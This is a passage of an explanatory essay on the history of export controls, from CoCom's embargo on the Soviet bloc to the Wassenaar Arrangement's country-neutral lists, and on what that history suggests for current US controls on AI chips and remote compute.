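# From CoCom's embargo to Wassenaar's country-neutral lists, and what the change implies for AI compute controls

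## Export controls that name countries and export controls that name goods

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and firms may sell, ship or transmit abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Controlled dual-use goods include machine tools, lasers, fast computers and, since 2022, the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Most trade needs no government permission, but exporters need it for the sensitive goods, software and technology on a control list, an agreed list that defines items by technical parameters.

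From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to deny strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was agreed in December 1995. Wassenaar lists the goods to be controlled but doesn't name target countries, and Russia was among its first members. US controls on AI chips, by contrast, single out countries, above all China.

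### What an export licence is, and what triggers one

An export licence is a government's permission for a specific export. The exporter tells a government office what the goods are, their value and quantity, who will receive them and for what purpose, and often includes a signed undertaking from the buyer. Officials then grant the licence, usually with conditions, or refuse it.

A licence requirement is therefore different from a ban, although it can amount to one, depending largely on the policy under which officials review applications. In the United States, that policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls on dual-use goods, moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from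 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security lists five facts about a transaction that can trigger a licence requirement. The first four, which determine most licence requirements, are the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The fifth is other conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project. The list appears in *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that takes an exporter through the rules in order.

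An exporter first looks up the item on the US control list, where each entry gives one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, covers instruments that measure gravity and gives three reasons, which are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks those reasons against a second document, the Country Chart, which lists countries down one side and reasons for control along the top. If the destination's row has an X under any of the item's reasons, the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. The US list names goods, and the chart makes the licence requirements for those goods vary by country.

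An exporter who finds no X must still check who will receive the item, because the government may restrict a recipient by name or because of who owns it. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) describes the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on listed firms to any foreign company in which such firms together own half or more. Stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed firms would be enough. The Bureau has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. For advanced AI chips, the controls also cover companies that are on no list. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a licence is necessary if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporting these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore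 requires a licence.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. It can cover goods too ordinary for any list, because US prohibitions on certain end users and end uses apply to everything subject to the regulations, listed or not. For example, a pump that needs no licence for use in a brewery may need one for use in a missile plant.

One rule can combine all four triggers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US chip rule of 19 November 2026 covers chips above set technical thresholds and adds destinations such as Malaysia and Brazil. It also takes into account ownership up the corporate chain, what a data centre will do with the chips, and for whom.

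A targeted control is a licence requirement that depends on who receives the good, whether a named country or a firm headquartered there. A country-neutral control depends on what the good is or how it is used, regardless of who receives it.

### CoCom and Wassenaar compared

Neither CoCom nor Wassenaar was founded on a treaty. A CIA paper released as *COCOM BOOK CABLE* (2008) described CoCom as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing under international law. Wassenaar is a voluntary association without formal means of enforcement, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

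Both also work by consensus, meaning every member must agree, but in CoCom this extended to individual sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* notes that any member, most likely the United States, could veto another member's export of a controlled good. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, points out that Wassenaar's members have no such veto. They agree on the list together, and then each decides on its own licences, a principle known as national discretion.

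| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Formed 1949, at work from January 1950, ended 31 March 1994 | Agreed December 1995, approved July 1996, at work since September 1996 |
| Members | 17 at the end: NATO without Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 33 founders, later 42, Russia among them |
| Target | Communist countries | No named state |
| Decision rule | Consensus, with a veto over members' individual exports | Consensus on common decisions; each state licenses for itself |
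| Legal status | Informal, no treaty | Voluntary, no treaty |

### Three senses of "country-neutral"

People who call Wassenaar country-neutral, or who propose a country-neutral regime for AI, may mean any of three things, and a regime can have one without the others. A regime has a neutral list if the list specifies goods and names no country. It has neutral licensing if officials treat similar applications the same way wherever the buyer is. It has open membership if rival states can join and help write the rules.

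CoCom kept lists of goods, but they existed to govern exports to Communist countries. Its membership was also closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* calls CoCom an exclusive, informal organisation whose operations were largely hidden from public view.

Wassenaar's control list is country-neutral, and its founding text says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Membership is open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's introduction, to states that produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and run fully effective export controls. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an applicant. The Arms Control Association (1997) listed Russia as a member in the regime's first months, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's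 *Basic Documents* (2015) lists Russia, Ukraine and the United States as participants, while China remains outside.

Licensing under Wassenaar is not country-neutral. National discretion leaves each member free to approve a machine tool for an ally and refuse the same tool to a rival. The founding text also provides for closer cooperation against military buyers where the behaviour of a state becomes "a cause for serious concern". The Arms Control Association describes the regime as aimed at "states of concern" to its members, though not at any particular region or group. This criterion is neutral in principle, since concern is supposed to depend on what a state does, but the members judge that for themselves and need not hold friends and rivals to the same standard.

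The United States produced an even sharper split in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips that applied to every destination in the world, which sounds as neutral as a control can be. Yet a group of allies and partners could receive chips without a licence under an exception. Many other countries faced a presumption of approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive ones a presumption of denial. The trigger was the same for everyone and the answer depended almost entirely on the country. (The Bureau never enforced this rule and rescinded it in November 2026.)

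The opposite case is easier to imagine than to find. A closed group of allies could publish strict criteria and apply them to every buyer, including its own members' firms. Rivals would get equal treatment under rules they had no part in writing, but they might not accept those rules even if they were fair.

### Compute, and why governments control it through chips

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, and the easiest to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms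 and trained models are easy to copy. The processing power of chips is easy to measure. And a small number of firms dominate key steps in making chips, so governments have few places to watch.

The law pushed in the same direction. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that for years the Bureau advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships no good, software or technology to the customer. The licence therefore applied to the chip, which crossed the border.

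The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. The Diffusion Rule, for example, also controlled certain AI models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work; 10,000 such chips, running at full speed without a pause, would need about 116 days.

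Limits on chips cap a buyer's computing speed, but they cap total work only indirectly, since a buyer with a tenth of the chips can in principle do the same work in ten times the time. Total work is also an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues note that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute.

### Rules about actors and rules about activities

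A rule can depend on who somebody is or on what they do. "No company with a Chinese parent may rent this much computing power without a licence" is a rule about actors, while "nobody may train a model above this many FLOP without a licence" is a rule about activities.

Legal labels are a poor guide to whether a control targets countries or activities. The Bureau files its orders against named persons, and its embargoes on whole countries, under "controls on activities". The November 2026 rule contains what lawyers call a data centre end-use control, but its main test is corporate nationality. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced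 SI chips* estimates that amount as roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A French firm could rent the same capacity in the same building to train the same model for itself without triggering this control. The control does depend on activity in one respect, because it exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content to consumers, provided that the parties file a report.

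The Diffusion Rule's control on models came closer to a rule about activities, because it applied to models based on the size of their training run, regardless of who trained them. But an activity threshold does not by itself make licensing neutral between countries. Officials were to presume denial for most destinations and approval for a short list of friendly ones, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

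Rules about actors and rules about activities are both hard to enforce. Under a rule about actors, an exporter has to trace ownership through subsidiaries and intermediaries, and a buyer can hide behind a front company. Under a rule about activities, someone has to know what the chips are used for after delivery, which is more intrusive for the customer. But a rival state has one clear reason to prefer rules about activities, because a Chinese firm can change what it does with a chip much more easily than it can change where its parent company is.

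A US laboratory that trains a model at home on chips bought at home exports nothing and needs no export licence. So even an export control based only on activities would restrict only foreigners, unless the country that wrote it put the same limits on its own developers.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the November 2026 US rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that the US government intends the rule to stop China from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales. Western governments once replaced an embargo on their rivals with a list that those rivals could help to write. Could controls now aimed mainly at China likewise become rules that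 apply to everyone, and would rivals accept them?

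## How CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc worked, 1949–1989

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Canada, West Germany, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. Several European governments doubted that an embargo was legal, and American aid did much to persuade them to join. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. From 1951 the United States threatened, under a law known as the Battle Act, to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc.

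Washington never carried out its threat to stop aid. The Battle Act let the president continue aid if stopping it would harm US security, and CoCom's approval of a sale gave him grounds to do so. By 1955, East-West trade had overtaken US aid, and the threat had lost much of its force.

The allies also had a military reason to take part. In December 1952 NATO decided to prioritize the quality of its forces over their size, because it could not match the Soviet bloc's manpower. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* argues that this decision committed the alliance to denying the bloc technology, because NATO would lose its advantage in quality if the bloc could buy the same technology.

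European governments wanted CoCom to stay informal. In the 1980s the United States campaigned to give it treaty status, then dropped the idea. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* reports that West European delegates had warned that their parliaments would not approve a body that limited national control over exports.

### Three lists and a rule of unanimity

CoCom had a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. The industrial list had three parts. Members embargoed the goods on International List I, sold those on List II only up to set quantities, and sold those on List III only if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported to CoCom.

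CoCom did not publish its lists, but an outsider could work out most of the industrial list from the published US list. The US list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so the remaining items were CoCom's.

All members had to agree to add an item to the list or remove one. A panel of the US National Academies, in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, approved of the rule for additions but thought it did harm when applied to removals. A single objection could leave the other members formally bound to a control they no longer believed in, and they might then enforce it carelessly.

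The list nevertheless shrank for long periods. Because it was secret, the available figures are estimates from published national lists and interviews. By these estimates, it had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. It stayed at around 150 from the mid-1960s to 1976. These counts are a rough guide at best, since one entry may cover a single machine and another a whole class of equipment.

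### One sale, from the factory to Paris

A West German firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a civilian buyer in Moscow applied first to its own government. Officials in Bonn compared the machine with the technical limits on the list, because CoCom left some less powerful goods to each member's discretion. If the computer was above those limits, the firm needed an exception, which permitted a single sale of an embargoed item. The government could end the matter by refusing to support the request.

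If Bonn supported the sale, its delegate in Paris put the request to the other members, who sent it to their capitals. In Washington it went to the State Department and then to a working group that also included the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with the CIA advising. If the departments disagreed, the request went up to more senior officials. Reviewers considered the computer's specifications, the buyer, the intended use, and whether Moscow could get a similar machine from a country outside CoCom.

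Members had 18 days to decide. If they did not, they automatically got two more weeks, and after that Bonn could grant extensions a week at a time. The United States had the worst record of meeting these deadlines. The US General Accounting Office examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American export control officials did not know the deadlines existed.

Delegates met once a week to consider requests, and one objection was enough to block a sale. A member could also agree to a sale on certain conditions, for example that the seller supply a less powerful model or that the buyer use it only for a stated purpose. If a German computer contained American parts, the firm selling it might also need a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department, even if all of CoCom had approved the sale.

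A government that lost the argument could still invoke its national interest and go ahead. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept difficult cases away from CoCom and settled them at a high political level. Britain did this when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

From 1974 to 1977 members submitted 5,322 exception requests, and CoCom refused 101 of them, or about 2%. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977, so in practice the veto was largely American. The low refusal rate is weak evidence that the system was lenient, because firms tried to avoid applications that were likely to fail, and a long delay could also lose them a contract. The United States also made about half of the approved requests, partly because its firms led the world in computers,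 which accounted for most of the value of approved exceptions.

This combination made the allies suspicious. French officials complained that a member without a particular technology would block another member's sale of it until its own firms had caught up. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the procedure to win business and found none. But smaller governments often asked their own companies for technical advice on other countries' requests, so a firm could learn about a competitor's deal.

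### Goods that went through third countries

A Soviet buyer could avoid these controls by ordering through a company in the West. Members therefore also required licenses for many sales to one another and to neutral countries. An exporter might have to obtain an import certificate from the buyer's government, usually with a pledge that the goods would not be re-exported to a forbidden destination. A delivery verification then confirmed that the goods had arrived.

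These papers were useful only if someone checked them. CoCom's secretariat in Paris had fewer than two dozen staff and no power to punish anyone, so national customs and licensing offices had to do the checking. Few members investigated buyers in other Western countries, and as a group they asked only a handful of non-members for the certificates. The National Academies panel called the monitoring of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system.

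### China moved from stricter treatment to favoured treatment

After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a China Committee, ChinCom, to run a separate embargo on China and North Korea. This embargo was stricter than the one on the Soviet Union, and the gap became known as the "China differential". The allies removed the differential in 1957, and for the next two decades CoCom applied the same controls to China and the Soviet Union.

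When relations between Washington and Beijing improved in the 1970s, some allies worried about a new differential in China's favour. West German officials feared it could break up CoCom, and French officials thought it would make a mockery of the organisation's security purpose.

Controls on the Soviet Union and China diverged anyway after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The CoCom members agreed not to propose any exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted, while the United States began to relax its own controls on China. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, describes how the Commerce Department moved China from the Soviet Union's country group into its own. The Reagan administration then adopted a "two times" policy, which allowed China to receive technology at twice the level permitted to the Soviet Union before the invasion. In 1983 it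 moved China into the same group as the West European members of NATO, with special limits on the most sensitive goods.

CoCom followed in 1985 by agreeing to process exception requests for China faster. It did not break up, although the Germans had feared it would. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, it stopped relaxing its controls on China.

The allies allowed computer sales to China because they had changed their minds about the buyer, though the computers were just as useful to an army there. CoCom combined a control list with discretionary exceptions, so the allies could do this without rewriting the list.

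### Why the controls widened again

Pressure for wider controls in the 1980s came partly from a change in what American officials thought they should protect. In 1976 a Pentagon task force published the Bucy Report, which argued that the embargo concentrated too much on finished products. A country that learns to design and manufacture a machine, rather than just buying one, can make many more and improve them. The report therefore recommended controlling know-how, complete factories supplied ready to run, and "keystone equipment", the machines on which a whole production process depends.

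Congress wrote this approach into the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Defense Department drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering 15 broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking.

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, that the idea made the control list longer. It could have shortened the list, since a government that guards know-how can worry less about individual products. But while officials can often tell a military product from a civilian one, the same manufacturing knowledge serves both. The Bucy Report even favoured controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, on the ground that they improved Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

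Domestic politics also favored strict controls. In the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet units used trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had equipped. After that, officials ran a political risk by approving a sale but not by refusing one. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers sold in shops around the world.

By 1985 CoCom had extended its controls to some machine tools, dry docks, robotics, software, telephone switching equipment and equipment for making semiconductors. Members also ended a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones.

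### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European companies had contracts to help build a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. The United States disliked the project, partly because the pipeline would make American allies dependent on Soviet energy. After Poland's Communist government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It then extended the restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American parts.

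The allies were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare against America's allies. Britain and France took legal steps to stop companies on their territory from obeying the American order. European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union, according to Lind and Mastanduno.

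The dispute took place largely outside CoCom because of the unanimity rule. Washington had also proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the CoCom list, but the allies resisted. The United States could block an ally's sale of a listed good on its own, but it could not add a good to the list without everyone's agreement. When it failed to persuade its allies, it tried to apply its own law in their countries.

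It is less clear how much this harmed CoCom. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the episode left the other leading members suspicious of American motives for many years, and that no other country later agreed to require permission for re-exports. But the National Academies panel found that members still agreed in principle to deny military technology to the Soviet Union, and they went ahead with tightening the CoCom list in the same years. The allies mainly objected to the use of export controls to punish Soviet political behaviour, and to the claim that American law applied in Europe.

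### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1987 it became public that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, had broken CoCom's rules by selling advanced computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. The machines reached a shipyard in Leningrad, which, according to the US government, used them to make quieter propellers for submarines that NATO had been able to track by their noise. Marks cites an estimate that new ways of tracking the submarines could cost the Pentagon as much as $8 billion.

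Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling to the United States, and the whole Toshiba group from US government business, for three years.

No member could veto this sale, because no one asked CoCom for an exception. The case showed that CoCom depended on each government to police its own companies, and that one breach can lead to another. Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French excuses were that the machines were only slightly above CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

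The claim that these machines made Soviet submarines quieter is plausible, since the machines went to a shipyard and quieter submarines appeared, but it deserves more caution than it usually gets. This evidence does not establish how much of the improvement came from these machines, especially if the Soviets were buying similar ones from France. If the claim is right, it counts in the embargo's favour as well as against it, because machines that made such a difference when they arrived must have been worth withholding until then.

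The Toshiba affair hurt those who wanted fewer controls. It broke two months after the National Academies panel published its case for reform, which included an estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The Multinational Monitor (1987) wrote that the panel's supporters had lost momentum. Wallerstein and Snyder date the end of any serious prospect of liberalisation under Reagan to the scandal. That may be too strong, because the 1988 trade law that punished Toshiba also reduced some licensing requirements.

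### Did the embargo hold back the Soviet military?

The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom, but a fairer test of the embargo is whether it helped the West stay ahead. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno treat as the authoritative study, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it delayed progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

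Mountain was assessing a policy that he had run. He also said only that the controls contributed to the lead, and nobody knows how long the lead would have been without them. The Defense Department later reported that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. His figures and the department's are unlikely to both be right unless they measure different things.

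The department blamed the shrinking lead on Soviet acquisition of Western technology. Much of its evidence came from a Soviet agent, code-named Farewell, who gave French intelligence the Soviet list of technology to acquire from 1979 to 1981, with a budget in roubles for each item. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. The agency's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

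That percentage measures how the Soviets got what they had, not how much they tried and failed to get. If legal sales were impossible, a large share of whatever reached Moscow would have to be stolen or smuggled, even under a fairly effective embargo. Spying and using front companies were also slower than placing an order, and they provided no instruction from the manufacturer and no reliable supply of spare parts.

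Even when the Soviets obtained Western technology, they often made poor use of it. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process put those quotas at risk. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had developed newer technology. In one chemical factory, managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning it three times anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude from such evidence that the Soviet economic system did more than CoCom to hold the country back.

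The chemical industry is a good test of this argument because the Soviets could openly buy a great deal of Western equipment for it and still remained dependent on foreign suppliers. It is a less reliable guide to the armed forces, which had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, and were reasonably good at innovation. A missing component may therefore have mattered more to the military than to a civilian plant.

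The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) took a middle position, concluding that the embargo had not prevented the Soviets from building capable weapons but had made them rely on simpler technology and spend enormous sums on military research. This seems the most defensible reading, although none of these studies could separate the embargo's effects from those of central planning. The evidence suggests that the embargo delayed Soviet technology by an uncertain length of time, probably most in fields such as electronics, where the technology changed quickly and few countries could supply it.

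### The complaint of discrimination

Soviet officials described CoCom as economic warfare. They saw it as a discriminatory barrier to the peaceful exchange of technology, meant to stunt socialist development and make capitalism look superior. In mid-1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that CoCom had "bled white" relations between East and West, and called many of the remaining bans "utterly ridiculous".

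American law gave this complaint some support. In 1962 Congress extended export controls to goods that could add to the "military or economic potential" of hostile nations. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed that its allies embargo all ready-to-run factories worth more than $100 million. CoCom's narrower criteria concerned military security, and the allies usually resisted attempts to widen them. But the industrial list still covered many civilian goods, and a Soviet hospital needed an exception to buy equipment that a French hospital could buy without one.

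The Soviet Union also chose much of its isolation. Marks points out that Stalin kept the country and its allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, and that neither the Soviet Union nor China sought open trade with the West in the early decades of the Cold War.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which stood outside both blocs, called the controls "technological imperialism". They said "undue restrictions" on materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes slowed their development and protected the West's industrial lead.

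The embargo also affected countries that were neither CoCom members nor its targets. A CoCom subcommittee sorted about 20 non-members by how far they shared its aims and how well they controlled exports. It placed India, Malaysia and Singapore among those that shared few of its aims and had weak export controls. The United States wanted such countries to block re-exports to the Soviet bloc and to control equivalent goods of their own. CoCom members increasingly considered those commitments when deciding whether to sell them advanced technology. An Indian firm's access to a Western computer could therefore depend partly on whether India's government would help enforce the embargo.

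## How CoCom was closed and its successor negotiated, 1989–1996

In 1989 the Communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall, leaving CoCom with an embargo on countries that were ceasing to be Soviet allies. Its members first shortened the control list, then offered their former targets easier access to technology, and finally closed CoCom. They then took more than two years to found a replacement, largely because they disagreed about Russia.

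### Shorter lists for the same targets

In January 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a review of the controls. On 2 May he proposed that CoCom drop 30 of the 120 categories on its industrial list and narrow another 13. The White House (1990) described the aim as "higher fences around fewer goods". The administration also wanted to replace what remained of the list with a "core list", written from scratch and based on the technologies that the Defense Department considered most important to the Western military lead.

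The proposal would have lifted controls on most ordinary personal computers and let banks and airlines in the Soviet bloc buy some mainframes. Computers up to half the performance limit that applied to China would have needed no licence, and civilian buyers would have received favourable treatment up to the full limit. Civilian buyers in the Soviet Union would have had largely the same access to computers as those in China.

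CoCom met in Paris on 6 and 7 June and agreed to much of this. A British minister told Parliament that CoCom had adopted a British proposal for a core list and would delete 30 items on 1 July (Hansard, 1990). The Los Angeles Times (1990) put the number at 38 categories, and the White House later spoke of a 33% cut, although 30 out of 120 is 25%. Some of these counts may include categories that members narrowed rather than deleted.

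The core list followed on 23 May 1991 and, according to the White House (1991), halved the controls left after the first round. If both percentages are right, about a third of the controls of early 1990 survived. Members also relaxed controls on exports to Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which had promised to keep Western goods from reaching the Soviet Union.

These cuts made the embargo milder but left its main targets in place. The core list was still meant to preserve the gap between Western and Soviet weapons. The 1991 agreement also let members keep national controls on deleted goods that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to carry them. Such goods could be dangerous in countries that CoCom had never targeted.

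### Iraq and the argument for a new purpose

Iraq was one of those countries. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony by a US group that campaigns against weapons proliferation, objected that almost all the categories freed from control in July 1990 had uses in making nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. They included a type of high-performance furnace that an American company, Consarc, was about to ship to Iraq. The Commerce Department had told Consarc that it didn't need a licence. In June 1990 the State Department alerted the Customs Service, which held the shipment for 20 days. The White House then had to intervene, because the new rules had removed the control.

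Their possible use in weapons programmes doesn't show that CoCom was wrong to decontrol all these goods, since many industrial goods can help such a programme. But the case shows the problem with a list designed around one adversary. Officials could reasonably decide that a furnace no longer mattered in the Soviet Union, and the same decision would make it easier to sell to Iraq.

Two months after the June meeting, Iraq invaded Kuwait. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) argues that discoveries about Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded governments that they would need some form of joint export control even without a Soviet threat. In 1991 and 1992, the Bush administration also tried to get the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to limit arms sales to the Middle East. According to the Congressional Research Service, this effort failed because the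 five could not agree on which weapons to sell and to whom.

The 1991 National Academies panel that had judged the embargo's past effects also argued for changing the purpose of export controls. It argued that the Soviet threat had shrunk because Soviet politics had changed, even though the Soviet Union still had most of its weapons. If so, trade that helped democratic reformers might do more for Western security than an embargo that held back the whole economy. The panel thought encouraging technology transfer to Eastern Europe was now in the West's interest.

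The panel saw new dangers in regional wars, terrorism and the spread of advanced weapons, and wanted export controls to address them. US law had usually dealt with proliferation under "foreign policy" controls, separate from the "national security" controls on goods that would add to a hostile country's military strength. The panel treated proliferation as a national security matter too.

But the panel also warned that controls might be less useful against the new dangers than they had been in the Cold War, because the countries of concern could change quickly and governments might struggle to agree on which they were. It therefore suggested concentrating on goods with particular end uses that posed an immediate or near-term threat, whereas CoCom had also controlled goods such as machine tools because they might strengthen an adversary over many years.

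Some of the panel's goals conflicted. It wanted to preserve the West's military lead over the Soviet Union, but also to help Soviet arms factories switch to consumer goods, which might require some of the same equipment. It proposed sharply reducing East-West controls and making them fully multilateral, but not ending them.

### A forum for former targets

After the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom decided at a high-level meeting in June 1992 to set up a Cooperation Forum, where countries undergoing major reform could discuss export controls with CoCom members. Nonpro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, explains that these countries would get easier access to technology in return for setting up controls of their own. Britain wanted to begin with simpler procedures. If a country then enforced its controls and made progress on democracy and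 arms control, Britain would support larger relaxations and eventually the country's removal from the list of targets.

A British minister told Parliament that the forum first met in Paris on 23 and 24 November 1992 (Hansard). It gave the former targets a place to talk but not membership of CoCom, and CoCom's members would still decide who had earned better treatment.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin wanted the restrictions lifted. When he met President Bill Clinton in Vancouver in April 1993, Clinton raised CoCom along with the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a Cold War law that tied trade terms to freedom of emigration. The declassified White House record, *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993), shows that Yeltsin handed Clinton five pages on CoCom and American restrictions. He complained that the restrictions were preventing Russia from building the Ilyushin-96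 airliner, a project that involved 19 American firms.

Yeltsin and Clinton gave reporters different impressions afterwards. In *The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia in Vancouver* (1993), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Yeltsin said they had decided to eliminate discriminatory limits on trade. He said Russians were "simply hurt" that America still treated them "as though we were a Communist country". When a reporter pressed Clinton on CoCom, he answered, "We are reviewing that, too." The White House (1993) released a joint statement that did not mention CoCom and promised only to work on removing obstacles to Russia's access to world markets in high technology.

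### Who asked for the closure?

CoCom's members agreed to close it seven months later. Lipson collected the published accounts of how this happened and found that they contradict each other.

Accounts differ on how CoCom came to be closed. The US delegation to the Wassenaar Arrangement traced the closure to the talks in Vancouver, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it once the Soviet Union broke up. According to the 1994 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the main push came from the United States, but in most accounts the Americans tried to save CoCom by loosening it further. In September 1993, for example, Washington eased its own restrictions on exports of information technology to most destinations. In these accounts, quarrels among the members and pressure from Yeltsin and the Georgian leader, Eduard Shevardnadze, convinced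 American officials that CoCom could not last.

Stephen Bryen, a critic of looser controls, claimed that the Clinton administration had set out to abolish CoCom and that the Russians had saved export controls. Lipson found no other report that supported this account.

The record of the Vancouver meeting shows that Yeltsin pressed for change and that Clinton was willing to consider it, but not that they decided to close CoCom. There is better evidence about who proposed a successor. Lynn Davis, who coordinated the American side of the negotiations for the State Department, told the Senate in early 1994 that the United States had approached its allies in mid-1993 with a plan for a broader body, "rather than sweeping away the CoCom arrangement". So the United States probably proposed the replacement, while the original demand for closure may have come from several governments. Lipson mentions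 worries about lost exports, fears that the controls were slowing market reforms in former Communist countries, and resentment of American dominance.

CoCom's members could have kept the organisation and admitted Russia. NATO also began as an alliance against the Soviet Union, and it survived. But CoCom's name was a problem in Moscow, where the news agency ITAR-TASS reported in March 1994 that Russia wanted a completely new body, not a reformed CoCom. The veto was another problem, because Russia could have used it to block Western sales to other countries. An American diplomat who had handled CoCom business in London had also warned in 1989 that unanimity would be much harder to reach among thirty or forty countries.

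### More than two years without a regime

Representatives of CoCom's 17 members met in The Hague on 16 November 1993 and agreed to end CoCom by 31 March 1994, according to Hansard (1993). They hoped to have new arrangements in place by then. In January 1994, before CoCom closed, national discretion replaced its veto.

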